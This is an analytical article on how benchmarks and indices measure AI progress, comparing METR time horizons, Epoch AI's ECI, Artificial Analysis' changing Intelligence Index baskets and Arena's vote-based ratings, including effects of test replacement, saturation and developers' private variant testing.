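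METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and considers them an improvement. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest, so there is little evidence behind the long end of the scale, where the newest models score.

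The mixture of old and new estimates can also mislead readers of other sites. Epoch AI's page for GPT-4 lists the model's time horizon as 5 minutes 22 seconds, close to METR's old estimate, beside a best score of 17 hours 25 minutes. The increase from the first figure to the second is about 7.6 doublings, but starting from the new estimate of 3.5 minutes gives 8.2.

METR's January comparison has no figure for the first reasoning models, so the table above combines the periods before and after September 2024. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, roughly divides the two. Its time horizon was about 5 minutes on the new tasks, half a doubling above that of GPT-4, which came out 14 months earlier. GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o, and its time horizon was 5.4 doublings higher. ECI also rose faster in the later period. On the December values, the frontier gained 6 points from GPT-4 to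 GPT-4o and 22 from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

The size of the acceleration in METR's series is much less certain than its direction. The intervals for GPT-4 (1.6 to 6.9 minutes) and GPT-4o (3 to 10 minutes) overlap, so the early pace could have been close to zero or several times the central estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, written when Gemini 3 Pro held the ECI record, found a much smaller acceleration in METR's series, 40% from October 2024. It found a 90% acceleration in ECI from April 2024.

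The best data point after GPT-5 is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which had a time horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. That is 1.7 doublings in six months, or 3.5 a year. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293. If GPT-5's estimate fell by the same proportion, the pace since GPT-5 would be 3.8 doublings a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours on these tasks as unreliable, which rules out the record of 17 hours 25 minutes. Including it would change little, giving a pace of 3.4 doublings a year.

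The ratio of 1.4 in the table is a poor guide to the past year because it compares the pace since GPT-5 with an average that includes the slow months of 2023 and early 2024. The pace since GPT-5, 3.5 doublings a year, is slightly slower than the 4.1 doublings a year on METR's line for models from 2024 onward.

METR's newest figure has the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which METR published in November 2026, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about a fifth faster than January's estimate of 130.8 days (4.3 months), but slower than January's estimate of 88.6 days (2.9 months) for models from 2024 onward. Because the January estimates vary so much with the starting year, the change from 4.3 to 3.6 months is weak evidence that growth has sped up during 2026.

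### Converting ECI points into time horizons

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it equated 5 points with one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, dividing 60 by the yearly rise in points gives the doubling time in months. The reasoning-model trend of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's January estimate for models from 2023 onward.

The match is partly luck. ECI's 14-point trend starts in September 2024, while METR's line starts in 2023 and includes more than a year of slower growth. A fairer test uses the same two models on both scales. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, ECI rose 23.8 points on the September values and 28 on the December values. The time horizon rose by 4.7 doublings on METR's old tasks and 5.9 on the new ones. The four combinations give these conversion rates:

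| ECI points per doubling | Old METR tasks | New METR tasks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 values | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| December 2026 values | 6.0 | 4.7 |

Epoch AI's rule of 5 points best fits the old tasks and the September values, as expected, since the rule predates METR's new tasks. Depending on the conversion used, 14 ECI points a year could mean a doubling every 3.4 to 5.1 months. That range is too wide to distinguish 4.3 months from 3.6.

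The individual models released since GPT-5 are weak evidence that the two series might be diverging. On the September values, Opus 4.6 is 5.0 ECI points above GPT-5, so its time horizon should have been about twice as long, or a little over 7 hours, but METR measured 12 hours. However, models scatter a good deal around any conversion. Claude Opus 4.5's ECI was within a tenth of a point of GPT-5's, yet its time horizon in January was one and a half times as long. Both models with longer time horizons than the conversion predicts are Anthropic's, so the excess may reflect those models' strengths on METR's largely software tasks.

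The most recent growth rates agree again. A doubling every 3.6 months would correspond to 16.7 ECI points a year at the launch rate, and ECI has risen by about 18 a year since GPT-5. The apparent gap between 4.3 and 3.6 months comes from comparing METR's November estimate with an ECI trend that ended in June. Once the autumn's ECI records are included, there is no clear sign that the two series have diverged.

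### Where the pace rose, held and fell

Both series that cover the arrival of reasoning models show faster growth afterward. ECI's ratio is about 2 on either set of values, and METR's time horizon rose much faster after mid-2024 than before. The remaining rows have no usable figures from before mid-2024, except for datamager's rough starting value, which suggests no acceleration.

Since GPT-5, ECI has grown steadily, growth on datamager's index has slowed by about 40%, and growth in METR's time horizon has held steady or slowed slightly compared with its pace from 2024 onward. The Intelligence Index and the arena ratings cannot be classified in any of these ways.

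ECI and datamager's index still disagree when both use the same models and dates. On the September values, ECI rose 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 12.0 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, a ratio of 1.05 between the second pace and the first. The same ratio for datamager's index is 0.61. Measurement error in ECI could explain most of the difference only in the unlikely case that o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both at the bottom of their 90% intervals, which would make ECI's ratio 0.67.

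A version of ECI that Anthropic maintains shows growth speeding up instead. METR examined the company's models, including unreleased ones, between August and October 2026. Globaia reports that METR found the models' scores had risen about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Adding other laboratories' models lowers the ratio to 1.4, which is also what Epoch AI's public scores give if the boundary moves from GPT-5's release to 1 October 2025. For roughly the same year, three stitched indices show a slowdown, a steady pace and a near doubling of the growth rate.

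## Averages of current tests and the effect of replacing them

The Intelligence Index is hard to place in that comparison because no set of tests it has used since February 2025 has lasted six months. Artificial Analysis has used 13 versions of the index in that time, although some changed only the grading. Replacing tests usually lowers the scores, and it also changes the gaps between models. The changed gaps are the bigger problem for estimating the pace of growth, because adding the lost points back does not restore the original gaps.

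### The current basket

Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, weights its four categories equally. The table lists the nine tests and the best score on each when Artificial Analysis launched version 5 on 27 October.

| Category | Test | Weight | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% | rating of 1812, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | 78%, Gemini 4 Argon |
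| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 33%, Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 15% | 46%, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10% | 67%, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 63%, GPT-6 Astra |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 10% | 72%, GPT-6 Astra |
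| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual questions) | 15% | 48 on a scale from −100 to 100, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

AA-Briefcase is the only test that produces a rating. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, and Artificial Analysis combines the results with pass-or-fail checks. Because the ratings are relative, an old model's rating can shift when new models join the comparison. To keep these shifts from changing the index, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, then converts the frozen rating to a percentage. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 66%, or 9.8 of the test's 15 index points. The rating on the model's page can still change, so Sebastian Raschka, who copies the scores into an online gallery of model designs, warns against recalculating the official total from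 the displayed results.

AA-Omniscience contributes to the index through accuracy, which has a weight of 10%, and through how well a model avoids giving false answers when it doesn't know, which has a weight of 5%. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on the original version of the test, compared with 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. With today's weights, those results would give Gemini 6.0 index points and Claude 6.4, although Gemini knew more of the answers. This scoring may suit a user who has to act on the answers, but it means the index does not measure capability alone.

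### Replacements and the top score

| Version | First used | Main change to the basket | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 6 August 2025 | Added questions about long documents | 68, GPT-5 |
| 3.0 | 2 September 2025 | Added command-line work and customer support | 73 by the end of the version |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Replaced general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition coding with office work, factual recall and research physics | 51, GPT-5.2 (January); 61.4, Claude Opus 4.8 (early June) |
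| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | Dropped a test of following instructions; upgraded three others | 60, Claude Fable 5 |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August 2026 | Changed the graders | 63, Claude Opus 5 |
| 4.2 | 4 September 2026 | Dropped graduate-level science questions; added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf | unavailable (leader: Claude Fable 5.1) |
| 4.3 | 7 September 2026 | Replaced customer support with AutomationBench-AA; adopted a harder Terminal-Bench | 53, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
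| 5.0 | 27 October 2026 | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; dropped three tests and upgraded three | 58, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | Regraded the physics questions | 65, Claude Fable 5.2 |

The figure of 73 comes from The Decoder's news report on the launch of version 4.0, which lists GPT-5.2 at 50 on that version, not 51. Artificial Analysis revised one of the ratings in the index while version 4.0 was in use, which may explain the one-point difference.

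These top scores don't form a clean measure of progress because the tests changed between versions. A single line through the scores would peak in December 2025, and the rise from 68 to 73 before that peak also crosses a version change. None of the ten tests in version 3.0 is in the current basket, and only two have direct successors there. Terminal-Bench was replaced by a harder edition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert questions, was replaced by HLE-Diamond, a revised selection from it.

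### Ceilings within a version

While a basket stays the same, tests near their ceiling limit how much the average can rise. By the end of version 3.0, GPT-5.2 scored 97% on AIME 2025, the competition mathematics test, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% on MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge test. If all ten tests had equal weights, perfect scores on these two, a fifth of the basket, would have added only 1.3 points to the index. The best model scored 11.6% on CritPt when that test joined the index in January, so a perfect score there would have added 8.8 points at the same weight.

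A test's practical ceiling can be lower than 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. Artificial Analysis has corrected both kinds of error in its tests. A model that answers a faulty question correctly loses the point, so scores may stop rising several points short of 100%.

Removing the easy questions from a test gives scores room to rise again but also changes the scale. Artificial Analysis did this to CritPt within ten months of adding it to the index, and now counts only 40 of the 70 questions in the revised edition. Suppose a model solves all 30 of the removed questions and half of the other 40. It scores 71.4% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset. If a later model also solves the 30 easy questions but solves 70% of the hard ones, the score rises by 11.4 points on the full set and by 20 points on the subset, which is 1.75 times as much.

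The factor of 1.75 applies only to models that have mastered the easy questions. A weaker model may still be learning to solve them, and the score no longer counts that progress. Knowing how far the best model's score fell is therefore not enough to convert the other models' scores.

### How new tests change the gaps between models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra just before two of these replacements. On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described its performance on the index as similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer. The next day, after the first change of tests, Astra led by 4 points on version 4.2. Three days later, after the second, Artificial Analysis reported a 6-point lead on version 4.3. The upgraded Terminal-Bench alone accounted for 1.9 of the 6 points, because Astra scored 59.1% on it and Sol 39.9%. Someone measuring OpenAI's progress over the summer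 could therefore have found almost none or a substantial gain, depending on the day.

The September replacements also lowered some models' scores far more than others'. The first column of scores below comes from July and August, when versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 were in use. The figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna come from a post by programmer and blogger Simon Willison.

| Model | Versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Fall |
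|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 42 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August edition) | 53 | 36 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | 14 |

The three strongest models lost 10 to 12 points and the others lost 13 to 17. The ranking barely changed, but the gap between Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grew from 10 points to 15.

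GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5, partly because Artificial Analysis halved the weight of GDP.pdf, on which Astra had scored only 33%. Some of the rise may also come from changes to the ratings in two minor versions in between. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, fell from at least 42 to 32. A harder basket of tests therefore does not always lower every score, and a score can change between versions without any change in the model.

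The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to download, grew from 3 points to 12 with the move to version 5. On the new basket, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. (Moonshot had announced the release of Kimi's weights but not yet carried it out. Among models already available to download, the best score was 32.)

Four new or upgraded tests, which carry half the total weight, account for nearly all of the 12 points. Claude's lead over Kimi was 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond, 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, 16 on CritPt and at least 18 on FrontierCode. Multiplied by the weights, these leads come to about 11 index points. The two models are nearly level on the other half of the index, and Kimi has the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

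The same stretching affects the measured pace of progress. Suppose the best open model in October was as capable as the best closed model had been some months earlier. Closed models would then have gained 3 points over those months on the old basket and 12 on the new one, so their pace would be four times as high on the new basket.

No single conversion factor would correct for this. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering. With version 5, the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest settings doubled from 10 to 20 points, while the gap for Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew by less than half, from 20 to 29 points. Both comparisons are within a single model, so differences between rival developers' products cannot explain them.

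A natural way to compare scores across the two versions is to find a model scored on both and add the points it lost to the later scores. The result depends on the model chosen. Between January and August 2026, the lead passed from GPT-5.2, with 51 points on version 4.0, to Claude Opus 5, with 63 on version 4.1.1. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.4 on version 4.0 and 56 on version 4.1, so linking the versions through it gives a rise of 10.4 points before the change and 7 after it, or 17.4 in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.2 on version 4.0 and, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), 46 on version 4.1. Using Gemini instead gives a rise of 6.2 points before the change and 17 after it, or 23.2 in total. The second estimate is a third higher than the first for the same period and leading models.

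Gemini fell further because version 4.1 gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. GPT-5.5 led Google's best model by 3 points when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in April. On version 4.1, it led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 9 points. The two models differ by different amounts on different kinds of work, so neither figure is the true distance between them.

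### Why Artificial Analysis replaces tests

Artificial Analysis gives three main reasons for its updates: relevance, saturation and resistance to gaming. It wants its tests to resemble the work people now give models, which increasingly means long tasks with files and software. It dropped IFBench, which tests instruction following, in June 2026 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September, both because of saturation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations in general as falling behind the progress they are supposed to measure. It also finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking, a pattern that saturated tests can produce even when the models are not converging.

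Gaming means tuning a model to do well on a particular test. This is easier when the questions and answers are public, and they may then also be in the model's training data. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.

If developers had tuned their models for the old tests, part of the fall at a version change would come from removing that inflation. The index would then have overstated the earlier pace of growth, and the new basket would be more accurate. The size of that part cannot be determined from the index, because scores would fall whether the new tests were harder or the models had been tuned for the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's biggest deficits were on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. Terminal-Bench-Science was new, so developers had had little time to prepare for it, but HLE-Diamond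 is largely drawn from Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions had been public for well over a year.

Artificial Analysis also recognises the drawbacks of frequent changes. It held back updates during the summer of 2026 to keep the index stable while several major models came out. In September it decided that models were improving too quickly to wait for version 5, so it brought some of the planned changes forward and introduced two new baskets of tests in four days.

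### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its stitched index, the Progress Index, with version 5. According to Artificial Analysis' *Indexes*, the Progress Index's scale stays consistent over time. The charts show each model at its best effort setting.

Such a scale can remain consistent when tests are replaced. Suppose an old model scores 27% on an old test, and a new model scores 73% on that test and 27% on a harder one. An index that replaced the old test with the harder one would show 27% for both models, and so no progress. If both tests have a slope of 1, item response theory uses the new model's two scores to estimate that the harder test is two log-odds units more difficult. The models' scores on the old test put the new model two units above the old one. These estimates imply that the old model would score about 5% on the harder test, which it has not taken.

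The method needs tests or models that connect the generations. Artificial Analysis said in June that it would continue to run IFBench on new models after dropping it from the Intelligence Index, and such results can provide that connection. It has stopped reporting MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, so the link between the models of 2024 and those of late 2026 probably depends on intermediate models that took both older and newer tests. An error at any step in that link would shift the scores of all later models relative to earlier ones.

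The firm does not specify in its descriptions which tests it includes in the calculation, which models connect them or how it handles a revised edition of a test. Those choices can affect the trend, so the Progress Index may not show the same slowdown since GPT-5 as datamager's index.

Running old models on the new set of tests would have been simpler, but Artificial Analysis has done this for few of them. On 2 November, six days after version 5 launched, only 15 of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that have a page on the firm's site had a version 5 score. Cost is probably one obstacle, since Claude Fable 5.1 costs about $13 per task to run.

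Complete results would have distorted the trend in a different way. Most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tried on Terminal-Bench-Science scored below 10%, and much older models would score even closer to zero. A chart of the last three years on such tests would be almost flat at first and then climb steeply, like the average of three hard tests in the earlier example. Progress would seem to accelerate late in the period even if capability had grown steadily.

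A continuous scale also makes it easier to track the price of a given level of performance. On its trends page, Artificial Analysis now plots the cost of running a model that reaches a given level on the Progress Index. On the Intelligence Index, a score of 50 would have meant something different each time tests were replaced, and a harder set of tests could have made the same level of performance appear to become more expensive.

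### The case for a moving basket

Replacing the tests in an index suits the buyers Artificial Analysis runs its website for. They compare models on the same day, so a change that affects every model does them no harm, and larger gaps between scores make choosing easier. Willison, for example, didn't need past scores to report in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the same score as GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind a model more than 25 times its size.

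A weighted average is also easy to inspect. Anyone can see which test produced a model's lead and change the weights to suit a particular job. A hospital that needs reliable facts, for example, could give AA-Omniscience more weight. Item response theory replaces chosen weights with a statistical estimate of general ability, which may be less useful to a buyer with a specific task.

Artificial Analysis used to distinguish less clearly between choosing models and measuring progress. In June 2026 it still described the Intelligence Index as a metric for "tracking AI progress". By October it described the index as a measure of performance on the kinds of work people do with AI today, and had a separate scale for changes over time. Readers who used the earlier scores to estimate growth were therefore following the firm's own description.

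The average can still give a rough pace of progress within a single version, as it did for the first half of 2026, but even then small gains need careful interpretation. When Artificial Analysis changed its graders in August, most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Frontier scores rose about 23 points a year on version 4.0, so that gain equals roughly six weeks of progress. Raschka's gallery stores the version and date with every score and ranks results from different versions separately.

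## Ratings from head-to-head votes

Arena never has to replace a saturated test, because its visitors submit new prompts every day. But its ratings can stay nearly flat while test-based indices rise. Claude Fable 5 scored 7.5 points higher on ECI than Claude Opus 4.6, about half a year of progress at the recent pace, but on 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) rated Fable 5 at 1504 and Opus 4.6 at 1503.

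The ratings used to rise quickly. In Arena's historical data, the average rating of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 in less than three years, but by late November 2026 it was only 1,516. Perhaps models have almost stopped improving at what visitors ask for, or perhaps votes have become less sensitive to the improvement.

### From votes to a rating

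Visitors who compare two anonymous answers can vote for either one, for a tie or for "both bad". Since May 2025, they have also been able to ask a follow-up question after voting. Two new models then answer it, with the winning answer as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports that about 30% of votes came from these later rounds.

Arena discards some votes before calculating ratings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters for prompts that try to make a model reveal its name (less than 4% of votes), the most frequently repeated prompts (around 10%), and users with anomalous voting patterns.

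The Bradley-Terry fit then finds the ratings that make the remaining votes as likely as possible. It uses shared opponents to compare models that were never matched against each other. A 100-point lead, for example, means winning about 64% of votes. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of votes against C.

Votes determine only the differences between ratings, so the overall level has to be chosen by convention. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena set that level by holding one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at a rating of 1114 in every recalculation.

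The adjustment for style adds extra terms to the fit:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + β_1x_1 + β_2x_2 + β_3x_3 + β_4x_4

Each x measures how the two answers differ in one feature: length, headers, bold text or lists. Each β (beta) measures how much voters reward that feature. The published rating uses only the strengths. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 55% of votes. It would have a 35-point lead without the adjustment, but the length term can account for all of it. When LMSYS (2024) first tried this, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

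Correcting for length can remove real quality, since some answers are longer because they contain more. The adjustment can also correct too little, because the four features leave out other ways of pleasing voters, such as a friendly tone.

### Why ratings can slow while test scores keep rising

Many prompts are too easy to separate good models. In a collection of arena-style votes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, someone typed "hey", both models replied "Hello!" and the vote was a tie.

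Suppose only a share q of prompts is hard enough to separate two models, and visitors vote for a tie on the rest. The stronger model's expected score is then

qσ(d) + (1 − q)/2

Here d is the difference in ability in log-odds units, and σ is the same logistic function as in ECI's equation. If d = 2 and every prompt separates the two models, the stronger one scores 88%, a gap of 347 points. If only 30% of prompts separate them, it scores 61%, a gap of about 81 points. Even a perfect model could then score at most 65% against the same opponent, a lead of 108 points. Visitors who pick an answer at random instead of voting for a tie have the same effect on average, as do prompts on which both models fail.

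A constant share of easy prompts would shrink the gaps between successive models by roughly the same factor, much like a change of unit, and leave the measured acceleration about the same. Growth would appear to slow only if q fell, meaning that the share of easy prompts rose. This may well happen as models improve, because a prompt no longer separates the leading models once they all handle it well.

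Suppose the best model's ability rises by one log-odds unit a year, while the share of prompts that separate it from the previous year's best falls from 60% to 45% and then to 30%. The top rating would rise by about 99, 73 and then 48 points a year. A test of hard problems could show steady or accelerating progress over the same years.

Voters' limited judgement leads to the same equation, with q as the share of prompts on which a visitor can tell which answer is better. Someone who asks for a mathematical proof, for example, may not notice the error in the weaker answer. A ranking based on hard prompts should spread the models further apart if easy prompts are the problem, but it may not if voters' judgement is the problem, because answers to hard prompts are also harder to judge.

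### Whether harder prompts spread the models further

Arena has had a separate ranking for hard prompts since May 2024. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes these prompts as more complex and demanding requests. An AI classifier selects them, and they account for 48% of the votes in the November 2026 text ranking. The table compares Arena's overall ratings with its ratings for hard prompts and for software and IT, all from 22 November.

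| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1547 | 1549 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 | 1530 | 1538 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 1530 | 1537 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1436 | 1459 | 1471 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1305 | 1320 | 1352 |

Ratings in the harder categories are barely more spread out than the overall ratings, if at all. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Granite, a small model from IBM, by 222 points overall, 227 on hard prompts and 197 on software and IT. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, released about eight months earlier, is 24 points overall, 17 on hard prompts and 12 on software and IT. Fable 5 is level with Opus 4.6 in all three rankings.

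These gaps are much smaller than the easy-prompt explanation predicts. If the 52% of votes on other prompts were all ties, Carbon's 24-point lead over Opus 4.6 would grow to about 50 points on hard prompts, and its 91-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash would grow to about 205. Its measured lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash on hard prompts is 88 points.

Mistakes by the classifier could explain part of the shortfall. In a 2025 LMArena test, a new classifier found only 60% of the prompts that a panel of stronger models had labeled hard. If that is still true, many hard prompts are outside the category, and the expected leads fall to about 30 and 115 points. The first is consistent with the actual lead of 17, given the uncertainty in the ratings, but the second is still well above the actual 88.

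The results for Claude Fable 5.2, the ECI leader, also fit this explanation poorly. It leads Arena's creative-writing ranking with 1525, 27 points above Opus 4.6, but is 14 points below Opus 4.6 on hard prompts. Fable 5.2 was new to the rankings, so both gaps could still change.

A narrower selection of prompts gives the explanation more support. Arena Expert, which LMArena launched in November 2025, ranks models on the hardest 5.5% of prompts. That December, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the expert rankings with the general ones. Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts but trailed it by 105 points on expert prompts.

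Progress between generations of OpenAI's models would also look at least 27 points larger on expert prompts than on general ones. The GPT-5 models and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 14 to 35 points higher on expert prompts, while the GPT-4 family scored 13 to 39 points lower. xAI's progress would look smaller on expert prompts, because Grok 4 scored 22 points higher on them and the newer Grok 4.1 scored 25 points lower.

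The type of prompt can determine whether a newer model rates above or below an older one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came out about five months after Google's Gemma 3 12B, another small open model. In the May coding ranking from Arena (2026), gpt-oss-20b was 52 points ahead of Gemma. In Arena's overall ranking from around September, it was 25 points behind.

Agentic work might separate models better, because a visitor can see whether a website works without being able to judge the code. Arena (2026) ranks models on such tasks in Code Arena, where an Anthropic model, probably Opus 4.5, led with 1504 in January. A month later, a newer Anthropic model, probably Opus 4.6, led with 1557 (Arena, 2026), with a margin of error of 33 points because it had only 419 votes. The gain of about 55 points is larger than the 36 points between the two models' text ratings, but the margin of error is too wide to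 conclude that agentic ratings grow faster.

Agent Arena, which the company launched in June 2026, can't settle this. It measures signals such as retries and file downloads instead of relying on votes alone, so its scores are in different units. Arena has also redefined some of the signals. Until September, the steerability score counted mistakes that models fixed after a user's correction, but not mistakes they avoided. The newest models needed fewer corrections, so the old definition understated their progress.

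Overall, the 2026 rankings suggest that easy prompts are not the main reason for the slowdown. They fit better with the explanation that voters struggle to judge hard answers, or that models have improved mostly at long tasks that a chat does not test.

### Tuning to voters and choosing the best variant

The easy-prompt equation can shrink a model's lead but can't reverse it, so it doesn't explain why actual ratings sometimes rank models in the opposite order from the test-based indices. Claude Opus 4.8 led the Intelligence Index in June 2026, and its ECI is 2.7 points higher than that of Opus 4.6. But in October, LMArena's data rated Opus 4.8 at 1482, about 20 points below Opus 4.6. With 64,000 votes and a margin of error of about 4 points, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and visitors seem to have preferred the older model's answers.

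A developer can also tune a model to please voters, which makes ratings rise faster than capability. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. The ordinary version is now 260th of 427 models in the text ranking, below Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B.

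Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the debate, says the tuned version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge also checked 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Disagreement is expected when two answers are close, so that figure alone doesn't show the ratings are wrong. Averaging over thousands of votes removes random mistakes, but not a shared taste for confident or attractive answers.

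Tone may also have contributed to the long-term rise in ratings. Chen, Chiang and colleagues note in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models appear more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. If voters like this, part of the gain between generations comes from tone, which the four-feature style adjustment does not remove.

Developers can also raise a rating through private testing. A developer can enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names and release the one with the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies benefited from this practice and that one of them had tested 27 private variants before a release. It argues that selective disclosure biases the ratings upward. LMArena (2025) counted more than 300 pre-release evaluations by April 2025.

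Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. In late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,403 votes and a 95% margin of about 9 points, which implies a standard error of about 5. With that standard error, the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would score about 10 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that the bias disappears as new votes arrive.

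LMArena disputed several of the paper's other claims. The gain of more than 100 points that the paper attributed to private testing came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores, not from arena data. The paper also reported a 112% improvement from training on arena data, but measured it on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI rather than by human votes. When the same model was entered twice and received ratings of 1069 and 1054, LMArena correctly pointed out that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who can choose the higher-rated of two entries still benefits from that error.

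The company also argued that any sizeable boost must come from a better model, and that it is good to help developers find their best version. That argument holds only if "better" means better liked by voters. Fresh votes correct a score that was high by luck, but a variant that is good at pleasing voters will keep its high score. Willison criticised LMArena's first response for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner's score.

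LMArena promised to tell all developers explicitly that they may test several variants of a model. Since September 2025, it has also marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after release.

A constant bias does not affect the measured pace of progress. If every record-setting model were rated 10 points too high, the difference between one year's record and the next would still be correct. The bias distorts the pace when private testing begins or becomes more common. A one-time gain of 10 points is negligible compared with the nearly 500 points gained in the first three years, but it would be a large part of the 24 points between Opus 4.6 and Carbon. Gains from tuning models to voters' preferences have no such fixed limit and could add to the measured pace year after year.

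In 2026, though, the models that score highest on tests have not been the ones that visitors like most. Epoch AI's *Models* gave OpenAI's September release, GPT-6 Astra, the highest ECI at the time, 166, yet no OpenAI model was in the top 15 of Arena's overall text ranking in November. Developers may now be putting more effort into long coding and office tasks than into chat, which would slow the growth of the ratings even if nothing were wrong with the votes.

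### Changes in the measure

Arena now adjusts its ratings for style by default, which it did not do in 2023. If newer models write longer and more heavily formatted answers, the adjustment lowers their ratings, and comparing them with older, unadjusted ratings understates growth. Arena's historical data includes text ratings with and without the adjustment, so readers can use one version throughout. LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable in the 2025 data, which suggests that voters' taste for length and formatting changed little over that period.

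The mix of prompts has also changed. LMArena reported a substantial increase in hard and coding prompts in 2025. Every model in the table above has a higher rating on hard prompts than overall, so a shift toward them would probably raise the top rating even if no model improved. The share of prompts labelled as instruction following fell sharply in 2025, but largely because LMArena had switched to a stricter classifier.

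Including follow-up votes from later rounds of a conversation lowered the ratings of all Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini models did better when the earlier answers in the conversation also came from Gemini. Comparing a record rating from before May 2025 with a later one can therefore give a result that depends on which company held each record.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. These prompts tend to be longer and harder and more often involve coding. They also produce no ties, because Arena discards the vote if the visitor skips it. Suppose A wins 40% of votes, B wins 30% and the rest are ties. A's lead is 35 points if ties count as half a win and 50 points if the fit ignores them. More votes of this kind should stretch the scale and make growth look faster, so they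 are an unlikely cause of the slow growth since then. (Arena also had to correct for two biases in these votes, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the company whose model had been answering before.)

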